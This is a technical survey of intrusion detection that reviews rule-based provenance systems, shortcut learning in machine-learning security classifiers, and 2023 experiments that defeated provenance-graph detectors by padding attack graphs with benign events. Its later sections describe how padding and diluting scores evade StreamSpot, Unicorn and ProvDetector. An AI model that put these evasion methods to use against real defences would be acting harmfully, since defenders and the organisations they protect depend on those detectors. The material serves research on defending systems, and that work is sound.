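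Even HOLMES relies partly on what was common in the past. To reduce false alarms, it ignores matches that also occurred during four days of benign activity. For example, the web server nginx reads the list of user accounts whenever it starts. If HOLMES ignored all such reads, it would also ignore reads by an attacker who had taken over nginx. It therefore learns how many bytes normally pass between the file and the program, and a second read exceeds that amount and counts as a match. More padding would only increase the total, but a harmful transfer within the learned limit could go unreported.

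### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *HOLMES* needed only 16 rules for its tests on three operating systems, because they describe effects and flows instead of particular malicious programs. But these rules refer to lists of trusted addresses, sensitive files and administrators' tools. *KnowHow* criticizes such lists as specific to one environment and in need of continuous updates.

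*KRYSTAL*, a framework from 2022, addresses a related problem. Researchers often write rules directly into program code and use their own data formats, which makes the rules hard for other teams to reuse. KRYSTAL stores audit events as a knowledge graph in RDF, a standard format for statements with a subject, a relation and an object. According to Heinzl and Nissl, it combines tags that spread along the graph with published detection rules and searches for attack patterns. It expresses the rules and patterns in the standard query language SPARQL, so an analyst can change a pattern without reprogramming the system. But its attack patterns contain no time limits, and analysts still need just as much knowledge to write a good rule.

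Zeng, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *WATSON*, tried to avoid expert rules by learning what events mean from how programs use files and other objects. WATSON represents each event as a head, a relation and a tail, for example the C compiler, `read` and a source file. It then assigns a vector $e$ to each part, using a method called TransE, so that for recorded events

$$e_{\text{head}} + e_{\text{relation}} \approx e_{\text{tail}}$$

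If the compiler is at (2, 1) and `read` is (1, 0), training pulls every file the compiler reads closer to (3, 1), so two source files end up close together even if their names have nothing in common.

WATSON next follows data from each file or connection to find the events that belong to one behavior. It adds their vectors, giving more weight to events that occur in few login sessions, and groups behaviors whose sums point in similar directions. Analysts then need to examine only one example from each group.

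The researchers illustrate this with an employee who disguises a confidential document as source code, tries to compile it and uploads it to a code-sharing website. He uses the same programs as in his normal work, but a document doesn't compile, so no data flows from it to a finished program. WATSON therefore doesn't group the theft with normal development. In a test with 17 daily routines and eight attacks, WATSON recognized behaviors with an average F1 score of 92.8 percent. It also reduced the analysts' workload by about two orders of magnitude.

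This is a large saving, but WATSON's vectors represent how programs usually use something, which is still a correlation. Its sums also lack positive rules' protection against padding. Suppose a theft has the vector (4, 0) and a normal routine points in the direction (0, 1). If ordinary operations on the same data add (0, 12), the sum is (4, 12). Its cosine similarity to the normal routine is 0.95, and WATSON merges groups above 0.85. This would be harder in practice, because the padding would have to involve the same data and common operations have little weight.

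### Rules from threat reports

Security companies and researchers describe new attacks in written reports, which contain much of the knowledge that rule writers need. *KnowHow* uses these reports automatically. One of its examples is a report that the password-stealing tool LaZagne scans a browser's directory for users' credentials. The log on the victim's machine might show only that a program called `la1` read a file in a Firefox folder, so a detector that looks for the name "LaZagne" would miss the attack.

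KnowHow turns sentences from reports into triples of subject, verb and object, such as "LaZagne, scan, browser directory". It also converts events into ordinary words, so Firefox becomes "browser", `cp` becomes "copy" and `execve` becomes "execute". It then turns the triples and the converted events into vectors and compares them. If an event is similar enough to a triple, KnowHow flags it as a possible use of the technique in the report.

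Single matches produce many mistakes, so KnowHow also checks whether the matches together form a plausible attack. An alert must include an initial compromise and a foothold, plus at least one further step, such as gaining privileges or moving to another machine. The initial compromise must come first. An administrator who scans the network for open ports may match one stage but is unlikely to match all three.

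KnowHow detected all 16 attack campaigns in its public and industrial test data. It raised 81 percent fewer node-level false alarms than NodLink and 90 percent fewer than Kairos, both of which are trained on provenance graphs. Its developers also report that it withstood several unknown attacks and mimicry attacks.

KnowHow still uses manual rules, however. People wrote the table that translates folders and commands into words, and they set the order of the stages. The comparison also relies partly on names, which may not show what a file contains. KnowHow also lacks the logical guarantee against padding. For each process, it keeps only the stages whose scores stand out, so added events that score high for another stage could in principle displace the correct one.

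### Combining learning with logic

Other systems combine explicit rules with learning. Heinzl and Nissl describe CAPTAIN, which uses tags much as SLEUTH does but learns its thresholds, and how tags start and spread, for each environment. KnowGraph uses weighted logical rules to guide a neural network that detects anomalies in graphs. The rules add knowledge that the network's training data may lack, but any logical guarantee covers only the rules, not the network's output.

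Learning can also come before the logic. In an experiment by Eckhoff and colleagues, a program grouped 1,900 alerts into six clusters by similarity. A logical solver then assigned a stage of attack to each cluster, favoring assignments in which the alerts' time stamps matched the order of the stages. In a separate demonstration, a language model translated threat reports into patterns with an explicit time order, and the solver checked short sequences of alerts against them. The creators of this method don't expect it to handle 100,000 alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* gives a figure of 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, so 100,000 would be about six weeks' worth.

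Simple rules are much faster. *SLEUTH* processed 79 hours of events from one Linux machine in less than two minutes. Running time depends mainly on what the rules can express, and conditions about uncertain or missing events are among those that increase it.

### Attacks that no rule describes

A rule can only find what its author anticipated. SLEUTH's designers reply that their rules are about attackers' goals, which attackers can't easily give up. An intruder may use an unknown flaw to get in but will usually still need to run new code, change an important file or send data out. The designers accept that an attack with only a brief effect may avoid running new code or changing an important file.

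The reply is weaker for attacks by people who already have access. SLEUTH and HOLMES both assume that an attack begins outside the organization, and most of HOLMES's later rules require an initial compromise. This requirement prevents many false alarms, but an employee who copies a confidential file from an internal computer may never trigger the initial compromise rule, in which case the rules that depend on it can't apply.

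In one DARPA campaign, the attacker logged in through SSH with stolen credentials. The audit data contained no direct evidence of the theft, so the researchers inferred it from what the intruder did next. SLEUTH reconstructed this campaign, in which the intruder downloaded and ran new programs. But it treats a session as benign after a successful SSH login, and its data-leak policy applies only to untrusted code. An intruder who sent data out using only programs already on the machine could therefore avoid the data-leak alarm.

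HOLMES treated SSH logins more strictly, and its false alarms in the live test came from administrators who connected from addresses outside the trusted list. It added up their suspicious actions as it would an intruder's. The researchers suggest trusting sessions after a successful login, as SLEUTH does. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also trust anyone who logs in with a stolen password.

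### Tags that spread too far

Untrusted data gets almost everywhere on a computer, so if every program that touches it counts as suspicious, most of the machine soon will too. For example, the command shell reads and rewrites its history file each time it runs, so one untrusted entry could make every later session untrusted.

Separate tags for code and data cut SLEUTH's data-leak alarms from about 122,000 to 159 in one Linux campaign, but 5,300 remained in another. SLEUTH also has exceptions that stop tags from spreading, including one for the history file and one for software updates whose source the system has verified. With the update exception, four Linux servers ran for three to five days and installed thousands of new files without an alarm. But an exception also protects an attacker who can use the same route, such as someone who has taken over a trusted software supplier.

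*HOLMES* measures how much control an attacker would have over a flow of information by counting the smallest number of separate programs the attacker would have to take over to control the whole path. A program started by the attacker's own process adds nothing to the count, since the attacker already controls it. If a hijacked web server writes to its error log and an administrator later displays the log with `cat`, the count is 2, because the attacker would need a second flaw to control `cat` as well.

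HOLMES ignores connections above a chosen limit. Its tests used a limit of 3, which would still admit the path to `cat`. Even so, the scores for benign and malicious activity were more clearly separated with this measure than without it.

### What a correct derivation proves

An alarm can follow correctly from the rules and still be false. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four levels of guarantee to make clear what a system has established. The table applies them to the data-leak alarm in the five-event intrusion:

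| Level | Question | For the data-leak alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Is it clear what counts as a match? | There is an exact definition of "data leak" |
| Evaluation | Does the program apply the definition correctly? | Someone has proved that the algorithm does so |
| Certificate | Can someone check a single result independently? | A separate program can verify each step from the records to the alarm |
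| Correspondence | Under what assumptions does the result describe what happened? | P's message really contained the passwords |

The records show that P read the passwords and later sent some data, but not that the data included the passwords. Even a perfect proof at the first three levels therefore leaves the last question unanswered.

Attacks across several machines require more assumptions. Suppose someone reads a password on computer A at 10:00:00, and a login occurs on computer B at 10:00:04. If the clocks can differ by up to $\delta$, the order is certain only when

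$$t_B - t_A > \delta$$

If the clocks may differ by ten seconds, the login may have come first. Large clock differences used to be common on the internet. In a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, only about 74 percent had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. No detector in Heinzl and Nissl's sample has a stated numerical limit for this error.

Heinzl and Nissl also compared 15 families of methods on 14 properties, and no family was best overall. Several families of learned and rule-based detectors could process raw streams of events. The families that did well on explicit definitions, links between several objects and easily updated knowledge were mostly logical methods. No family was more than partly resistant to manipulated evidence. Heinzl and Nissl made these judgments once, with AI assistance and without a second independent assessment. They also founded a company that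 develops a reasoning engine, so they have a stake in the subject, but they did not include that engine in the comparison and have released the evidence behind their judgments.

### Missing and altered records

If the event that connects two steps is missing from the log, a rule that needs the connection can't fire. During *SLEUTH*'s evaluation, recording problems left an entire Windows campaign and parts of a Linux one out of the data. The researchers excluded the Windows campaign and counted only the Linux items that were recorded, so the result of 174 items found and two missed doesn't include these gaps.

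HOLMES can tolerate some missing evidence because its score doesn't require every stage, and it still reported one attack whose records were incomplete. Adding more knowledge about the events that were recorded is less likely to help. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026) describes Auto-Prov, which uses language models to build provenance graphs from different kinds of logs and adds information about what the parts of each graph do. The paper's tests suggest that this information can't correct an incomplete graph by itself and may amplify the noise.

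A missing record can also mislead in the other direction. Let $K$ be everything that the system knows and $q$ the claim that a login occurred. Then

$$K \not\models q \qquad \text{is different from} \qquad K \models \neg q$$

On the left, the evidence doesn't establish that there was a login, while on the right it establishes that there was none. A detector may treat the two as the same only if there is good reason to believe that the log contains every login.

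An intruder with enough control may also delete or falsify records. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on provenance-era detectors for how they treat this possibility. Of these, 28 assume that the recorded evidence or the system that captures it is trustworthy, or exclude manipulation. SLEUTH, HOLMES, WATSON and KnowHow all assume a trustworthy operating-system kernel and recording system. This is a reasonable way to limit a research problem, and an attacker without control of the kernel may be unable to change the records. But none of the 38 papers specifies which conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged some records.

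Some logging systems, including ones that use protected hardware, can show whether anyone altered a record after the system stored it, though events may still disappear before they are stored. Heinzl and Nissl found no detector that uses such guarantees in its reasoning, for example by reporting "undetermined" when part of a log is missing.

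## From 2020: tests of what security classifiers have learned

Researchers have to find out by experiment what a neural network relies on, because they can't see this by reading its numbers, as an analyst can by reading a rule. A network that relies on a shortcut can still score well on test data. Researchers usually take the training and test examples from the same collection, so a shortcut that works on one set will also work on the other.

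*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Either the object's shape or its position was enough to tell the training pictures apart, and the network learned to use position. When position no longer predicted the answer, the network did no better than guessing.

### How to find out what a classifier relies on

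One method explains a single prediction by dividing its score among the parts of the input. In the toy detector, whose score is $3a + 2b - 0.5r$, an attack with both traits and three file reads scores 3.5, with contributions of 3, 2 and −1.5. The division is exact only because the detector is linear. For a neural network, tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate the contributions. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) warn in *AI/ML for Network Security* that such explanations can mislead, depending on which predictions the researcher examines.

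A readable substitute approximates the whole of a complex model. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes how to build one by generating new inputs, labeling them with the complex model, and training a decision tree on the result. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a connection came from a certain address range. The tree's fidelity is how closely its labels match those of the complex model. A tree with high fidelity can still give wrong labels, because it also copies the complex model's mistakes.

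A researcher can also remove or alter a field and see whether the score falls. Changing the field only in the test data shows how the existing model reacts. Changing it in the training data too, and then retraining, can give a very different result, because this tests whether the remaining fields contain enough information to classify the events.

Researchers can compare a classifier with a trivial method without access to the classifier's internals. If counting packets works as well as a neural network, the network's high score on that data is no evidence that it learned anything deeper. But the comparison doesn't prove that the network counts packets.

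Finally, researchers can keep related records on the same side of the split between training and test data. If packets from one connection are on both sides, a classifier can score well by recognizing the connection. Splitting by time prevents a classifier from training on events later than those in its test. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) tested simple detectors in 672 configurations on seven datasets. Shuffling the records before splitting them inflated the scores of models trained on labels, but not those of the methods they tested that don't use labels.

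### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

The work of Arp and colleagues was the turning point for security, and later studies of network traffic and vulnerable code build on it. Earlier critics had mostly written about one field at a time. Arp and colleagues listed ten pitfalls that affect all of these fields, then checked for them in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper independently and discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. When in doubt, the reviewers decided in the paper's favor.

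Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem, affected 90 percent of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where training uses information that would not be available in practice, affected 73 percent. The papers discussed only 22 percent of the instances of pitfalls that the reviewers found.

The reviewers rated spurious correlations as clearly present in only 20 percent of the papers. The true share may well be higher, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether the problem was present when a paper made no attempt to explain its model's decisions. The 30 papers were not a random sample. The researchers contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied all agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

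To find out how much the pitfalls matter, Arp and colleagues repeated experiments in four fields, starting with Android malware. Researchers in this field often take apps from a large collection and count an app as malicious if enough virus scanners flag it. About 80 percent of the collection comes from Google Play, but about 70 percent of the apps that at least ten scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing which store an app came from.

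Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. The share of malware that DREBIN detected fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because most of the apps were benign in both cases. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address `play.google.com`.

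The second case was VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerable source code, such as code that may write more data into a memory buffer than fits. In its data, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe code. Using an explanation method, the researchers found that the pieces of code that mattered most to the network included brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers. A linear classifier that used only groups of three neighboring tokens was 18 times smaller than VulDeePecker. With 2.9 percent false positives, it found 96.3 percent of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8 percent.

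VulDeePecker's preprocessing also replaced numbers with placeholders and cut each snippet to 50 tokens, which often removed the size of the buffer or of the data. It could then be impossible to tell whether the data would fit in the buffer, and no training could fix this.

The third case, identifying programmers by their style, had a more encouraging result. The data came from a programming contest in which many participants pasted the same personal template into every solution, including code they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48 percent. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6 or 7 percent below the original. The classifiers had relied on the templates when these were available, but could learn more useful signs of style without them.

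The last case was Kitsune, an anomaly detector for network traffic. It calculates 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a thirteenth. Arp and colleagues compared it with a method that only counts packets in a ten-second window. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic, the method raises an alarm outside the range from

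$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{to} \quad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

With quartiles of 100 and 140 packets, for example, the method treats anything from 40 to 200 packets as normal. On a recording of a simulated infection by Mirai, malicious software that spreads between household devices, it caught 99.6 percent of the malicious packets with one false positive per thousand. Kitsune caught 88.2 percent. The simulated infection produced a flood of packets, which probably made it far more conspicuous than a real one. Arp and colleagues argued that this recording could not justify using 13 neural networks. They did not conclude that counting packets is a good way to find Mirai, or that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

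### A VPN detector that recognized file formats

Jacobs and colleagues built TRUSTEE, a tool that extracts a decision tree from any classifier. It trains many candidate trees, selects the one that agrees best with the others, and can cut it down to the few branches that handle most of the data. An expert must then judge whether the tree's rules make sense.

The researchers applied TRUSTEE to a neural network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. The network used the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its reported precision and recall were both close to 100 percent. The decision tree that TRUSTEE extracted from it had only three checks, each on a single byte, and reproduced every decision the network made on the test data.

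The first question was whether byte 49 is at most 17. The non-VPN recordings all begin with an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the two devices. About 90 percent of the VPN recordings lack this header, so the rest of their data starts earlier. In those files, byte 49 is the transport protocol code, which was always 6 or 17. In the non-VPN files, it is part of a laboratory computer's hardware address and is usually larger. The network could therefore separate the classes by how the files were saved.

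Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like non-VPN traffic. The tree would now get all of these samples wrong, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The network had other shortcuts to use, and it did about as badly as a coin flip only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree's predictions had matched the network's perfectly on data in which all the shortcuts agreed, so that data couldn't show which of them the network used.

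A second case involved attacks on Heartbleed, a flaw that let an attacker make a server send back pieces of its memory. A classifier trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular collection of simulated attacks, detected these attacks perfectly. But the attack tool had left its connections open between messages, which gave them unusually long total waiting times. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and closed each connection after the server's reply. The classifier missed all 1,000, even though the server's replies were about as large as before, so the evidence of the theft was still in the classifier's input.

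Jacobs and colleagues found confirmed or possible problems in all seven published models they examined. They caution that finding a single shortcut with their method is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none does not show that the model is sound.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

A high score can be suspicious in itself if the classifier's input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers on finding vulnerable code with machine learning. In 88 percent of them, the task was to decide whether a single function is vulnerable without seeing the rest of the program. For more than 90 percent of the functions in the most popular datasets, this is impossible to decide from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives will crash if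 the number is zero, but whether that ever happens depends on the code that calls the function.

Published models got high scores even though the necessary information was missing, so something else in the data must have predicted the labels. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no information about the order or structure of the code, and it performed about as well as the leading models. They concluded that there was no evidence that such models can find vulnerabilities in single functions.

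Log data have a similar problem. Many recent detectors use neural networks to learn the normal order of events. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six public datasets and found that most of their anomalies have little to do with order. Simple methods were enough to reach high detection rates.

The code and results in their repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, show why. The HDFS dataset, which contains logs from a distributed file system, has 16,838 anomalous sequences of events. Only 316 of these contain the same events in the same numbers as some normal sequence, and only 17 also have them in the same order. Order can therefore help detect at most about 300 of the anomalies, or 2 percent. A detector that compared only event counts had an F1 score of about 96 percent. On BGL, a supercomputer log, a detector that reported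 any event type missing from its training data scored about 99 percent.

These two datasets mostly record technical failures, which involve no attempt to avoid detection. They are therefore a poor test of whether a detector could find an intruder who uses only familiar events in their usual numbers. They also can't reveal the advantage of neural networks for logs, so they don't show that neural networks are useless for that purpose.

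### Encrypted traffic in 2026

Most network traffic is now encrypted, so a classifier has to use packet headers, sizes and timing to determine which application, VPN service or malware family produced the traffic. Headers contain many possible shortcuts, and three studies from 2026 measured their influence in different ways. All three used the VPN dataset in which Jacobs and colleagues had found the misaligned headers four years earlier.

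*Bias in the Shadows*, published in January, describes BiasSeeker, a tool that looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier. It extracts every field from the packets and measures how closely each field $X$ is associated with the label $Y$, using adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about a variable, $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing the field reduces the uncertainty about the label, and $E[I(X;Y)]$ is the reduction expected by chance. Without the correction for chance, a field with a different value in every packet would seem to predict the label perfectly.

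In the earlier toy data, one address range contained 475 of the 500 attacks and 25 of the 500 benign connections. The AMI between the range and the label is about 0.71. Shortcuts and real signs of an attack can both score high, so a person has to examine the highest-ranking fields.

The researchers applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets and sorted the suspicious fields into three types. Addresses, ports and server names can reveal the label directly. Sequence numbers and time stamps have arbitrary starting values that identify a session, although the differences between values are meaningful. Fields of the third type depend on the network. For example, the TCP window size, which is how much data a computer can currently accept, had a very different distribution on a fast, stable network than on a slow, unreliable one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 2.36,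 compared with 0.06 for packet length.

They then removed or disguised the fields in six datasets and tested a decision tree and NetMamba, a large pre-trained model. Hiding addresses and ports reduced accuracy in every case. On the VPN dataset, setting them to zero reduced NetMamba's accuracy from 88.5 to 83.1 percent. Hiding the other fields had mixed effects and sometimes improved accuracy slightly. On another VPN dataset, removing sequence numbers reduced NetMamba's accuracy by more than ten percentage points but the decision tree's by less than two. A field's association with the label therefore doesn't determine how much a particular model relies on it.

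*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, September 2026) looked more closely at the VPN dataset. It described each connection only by its two port numbers and protocol. On average, 87 percent of these combinations occurred with only one of the 15 applications, and 78 percent of packets belonged to such a combination. A simple classifier that used only the ports and the TCP sequence number identified the application with 93.3 percent accuracy.

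A neural network given the first 600 bytes of each packet, without the addresses, did no better, at 93.6 percent. When the researchers also hid the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgment numbers in the test data, its accuracy fell to 50.2 percent. A second network, trained with those fields hidden too, reached 91.1 percent. The first network depended on those fields, or at least could not classify accurately without them. The second used other information, but its accuracy doesn't show whether that information was a real characteristic of the applications or another shortcut.

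In October 2026, Yu, Lin and colleagues studied this ambiguity in *Shortcut in Generalization*. On a dataset of malicious and benign traffic, setting the addresses to zero only in the test data reduced the scores of two pre-trained models by 11 to 13 points. Retraining with zeroed addresses restored the scores almost completely. The researchers conclude that most of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test data, so it doesn't measure how much information the addresses had supplied. They tested a third model, ET-BERT, on different data. Its score fell from 82.4 to 4.3 percent and recovered only to 35.3 percent after retraining.

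Yu and colleagues also varied what the training and test data had in common. When every source address in the test data also occurred in training, accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher than when none did. With the identifying fields hidden, the advantage was only about 8 points. In another experiment, they put all connections started by the same computer on the same side of the split. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the classes:

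| Model | VPN data, random split | VPN data, new computers | Malware data, random split | Malware data, new computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On the VPN data with a random split, the better pre-trained model is 28 points ahead of the linear classifier. When the test traffic comes from computers that are not in the training data, the gap is less than 5 points. Most of the large models' apparent advantage therefore came from recognizing computers in the training data. Holding out whole computers also makes the training data less varied, which may explain some of the fall in scores. Still, an organization that installs a ready-made classifier will be using it on traffic from new computers.

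### When the network changes, and when an attacker changes it

These experiments mostly show that a classifier fails when the data change. Evasion is a different failure, although the same shortcut can cause both. A shortcut stops working by accident when the correlation behind it no longer holds, for example because a company buys new routers. An attacker can use a shortcut to evade the classifier if it makes the decision boundary exploitable.

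An accidental failure implies an exploitable one if the attacker can cause the same change, the attack still works afterward, and the resulting mistake is a missed attack and not a false alarm. The examples differ in this respect:

| Shortcut | What could break it by accident | Could someone evading detection use it? |
|---|---|---|
| An extra header in non-VPN recordings | Recording all traffic in the same format | No, the network's operator chooses the format |
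| Heartbleed connections that stay open | A different attack tool | Yes, at almost no cost |
| A flood of packets from Mirai | A slower infection | Yes, but the infection would spread more slowly |
| Links to Google Play in benign apps | Malware from Google Play | Yes, by adding the link to an app |
| A window size typical of one network | A slower connection | Perhaps, if the sender can set the window without disrupting the attack |

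The converse doesn't hold, because a correlation can be stable for years and on every network, then fail as soon as someone exploits it, as with the file reads in the toy detector. A test on another organization's data would reveal this weakness only if the data included attempts to evade the detector.

In the experiments with hidden fields, a drop in performance that disappears after retraining is weak evidence about what the data contain. But an attacker faces the model currently in use, so the drop still matters if the attacker can produce the altered input. An attacker can change address, but can't carry on normal two-way communication from an address made of zeros.

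### Would better data be enough?

These failures may all come from bad experimental practice, which good data and careful evaluation would fix, and there is evidence for this. The programmer-identification methods recovered most of their accuracy after Arp and colleagues removed the templates. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which describes a platform for collecting network data, goes further by repairing the data collection itself.

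The netUnicorn researchers trained four models and used TRUSTEE to extract a tree from each. The top of every tree was the same and relied on a packet's time to live, a counter that limits how many routers it may pass through. LIME and SHAP also ranked this field first in all 100 samples examined. Almost all the computers that produced benign traffic were on the same flat campus network, so their packets had the same time to live. After the researchers changed the experiment and collected new data, the models relied instead on the window size that the responding computer first offered. After another round of changes, the trees contained no obvious shortcuts.

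This is probably the best available procedure, and it would have prevented the failures with the VPN headers and the open Heartbleed connections. But it only removes shortcuts that someone recognizes. Researchers can vary only the settings they think of, and finding no obvious shortcut in a small decision tree is limited evidence that a large model uses none. Which fields to remove also depends on the classifier's purpose. According to *Bias in the Shadows*, a server's name may be a valid clue to which app someone is using but an unreliable sign of malware.

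Some of the recommended data may also be impossible to get. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't always avoid biased samples, inaccurate labels or laboratory tests, since testing an attack on a real organization may be unethical. Even a perfectly representative sample of past attacks would leave out attempts to evade the new detector. Adversarial training can add simulated attempts, but Risse and Böhme had already found that models for detecting vulnerable code adapted to the particular semantics-preserving code changes they were trained on.

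More examples also can't supply information missing from the records, so Risse and colleagues propose changing the task to include more context. For events, the equivalent is to record how the events depend on one another.

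## From 2023: evasion and retesting of detectors trained on provenance graphs

A provenance graph records how events depend on one another, so a detector trained on such graphs has information that a sequence of system calls leaves out. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018), in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection*, expected this to make detectors much harder to evade. An intruder may get in through a single inconspicuous event, but its effects have to spread before the intruder gains anything. In their example, an insider runs a script that collects every document on a server. To steal the documents, the insider must also send them to another machine or copy them to a storage device. Each step may be allowed on its own, but the graph connects them.

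They also thought that attackers would find it hard to imitate the structure of normal activity, partly because they would need to know which structures the detector uses. They claimed that, with complete recording, the graph of an intrusion must differ from the graph of legitimate activity. This is too strong, since an intruder with a stolen password can issue the same commands as an administrator. Most intrusions probably do leave a different graph, but a graph may have millions of edges, and most learned detectors reduce it to a short list of numbers before comparing it with anything. These detectors can recognize an intrusion only if those numbers still reflect the difference.

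### From a graph to a vector

In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, analyzed five of these detectors and found a common design. (Xueyuan Han was also an author of the 2018 paper and of Unicorn, one of the five detectors.) They wrote the design as

$$f(G) = \mathbf{1}\Big[F_\delta\big(E_\lambda^\kappa(N_\beta^\gamma(G))\big) \geq \alpha\Big]$$

The function $N$ cuts the graph $G$ into substructures. Each contains a node and its surroundings within $\beta$ steps, and $\gamma$ limits how far it can branch. $E$ then encodes $\kappa$ of these substructures as fixed-length vectors, using the method $\lambda$. $F$ measures their distance to the nearest of the vectors $\delta$ that the detector learned from benign graphs. If the distance is at least $\alpha$, the result is 1, which means an alarm.

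The five detectors cut and combine the pieces differently:

| Detector | Pieces | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | Neighborhoods of nodes | Adds them up with equal weight |
| Unicorn | Neighborhoods up to three steps deep | Records the relative frequency of each kind |
| ProvDetector | Paths of up to 10 steps | Keeps only the 20 rarest |
| Pagoda | Paths | Averages how unfamiliar their events are |
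| Full-graph autoencoder | The surroundings of each node | Averages the nodes' vectors |

Goyal and colleagues built the autoencoder themselves, modeling it on SIGL, a detector for software installations. The autoencoder is a graph neural network, in which each node's vector depends on its neighbors' vectors.

A detector loses much of the causal history when it divides the graph into small neighborhoods. Suppose an intruder hijacks a browser, which starts a chain of processes, A, B, C and D, each started by the one before. Process D then reads an ordinary settings file and contacts a familiar website. The full graph links D back to the hijacked browser, but the browser is four steps away, so a neighborhood of depth three around D contains A, B and C but not the browser. That neighborhood may be identical to the neighborhood of a legitimate process. A rule-based system such as SLEUTH has no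 such limit on distance, because it passes an "untrusted" tag from each process to the next.

Some detectors also discard names. StreamSpot reduces `/etc/shadow` and a holiday photograph to the same letter, F for "file".

### Why added events can hide an attack

Wagner and Soto had hidden attacks among system calls that served as semantic no-ops. Goyal and colleagues did the same with whole pieces of a graph. Their attacker leaves the original attack unchanged but also performs ordinary actions, far enough from the point of entry that the detector doesn't connect the two. The effect of these actions on the score depends on the encoding.

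StreamSpot gives every piece equal weight. It turns each one into a vector of +1s and −1s, adds the vectors and keeps only the sign of each total. In an example with three positions, the vectors for an attack's pieces might add up to (4, −2, 3), with the signs (+, −, +). Suppose a common benign piece has the vector (−1, −1, +1). If the attacker adds five copies of it, the total becomes (−1, −7, 8). Its signs now match the benign piece's, (−, −, +), so the distance between the attack and the benign piece is zero.

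Unicorn uses relative frequencies, because a graph keeps growing and the detector must compare graphs of different sizes. This lets an attacker dilute the evidence. If 10 of the 100 pieces in an attack graph are unfamiliar, they make up 10 percent of it. After the attacker adds 900 familiar pieces, the same 10 make up only 1 percent. In general, if $u$ of $m$ pieces are unfamiliar and the attacker adds $n$ familiar ones, the unfamiliar share is

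$$\frac{u}{m+n}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Unicorn also compares the mix of familiar pieces and how it changes over time, so the attacker has to add them in their usual proportions and keep doing so while the attack continues.

The 10 unfamiliar pieces are still in the graph, and a detector that raised an alarm for any unfamiliar piece would find them. But it would also raise an alarm whenever someone installed a new program. Averaging over the whole graph avoids many of those false alarms, but it can hide an attack for the same reason.

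An attacker can evade ProvDetector even though it ignores common activity and examines only the 20 rarest paths. It measures rarity by how often the events on a path occur, then checks whether each selected path is close to paths from its training data. A benign path can be both rare and familiar by these measures, for example if it is unusual within each training graph but occurs in many of them. An attacker who repeats such a path 18 times can fill 18 of the 20 places. This leaves room for at most two attack paths, and ProvDetector needs three unfamiliar paths to raise an alarm.

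Han and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a provenance graph only grows, because nobody can undo what has already happened. This should favor the defender, since an attacker can add evidence but not remove any. A monotonic score, which never falls as events are added, would keep that advantage, but with these encodings added events can lower the score.

### The experiments of 2023

Goyal and colleagues used two public datasets. The first, which StreamSpot's developers released, contains 600 recordings, 100 of one attack and 100 of each of five everyday activities, such as checking email. The researchers trained the detectors on just one activity, browsing a news site, so that only a narrow range of behavior would count as normal. The second, from a DARPA exercise, includes an intrusion through the Firefox browser amid a wide range of ordinary activity.

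They tested StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector on both datasets, and Pagoda and the autoencoder on the first. Every attack evaded every detector tested on it. The table shows roughly how many edges they had to add, with the number as a share of a normal graph in brackets:

| Detector | StreamSpot data | DARPA data |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 (100%) | 80,000 (1.6%) |
| Unicorn | 40,000 (14%) | 80,000 (1.6%) |
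| ProvDetector | 9,000 (3%) | 10,000 (0.2%) |

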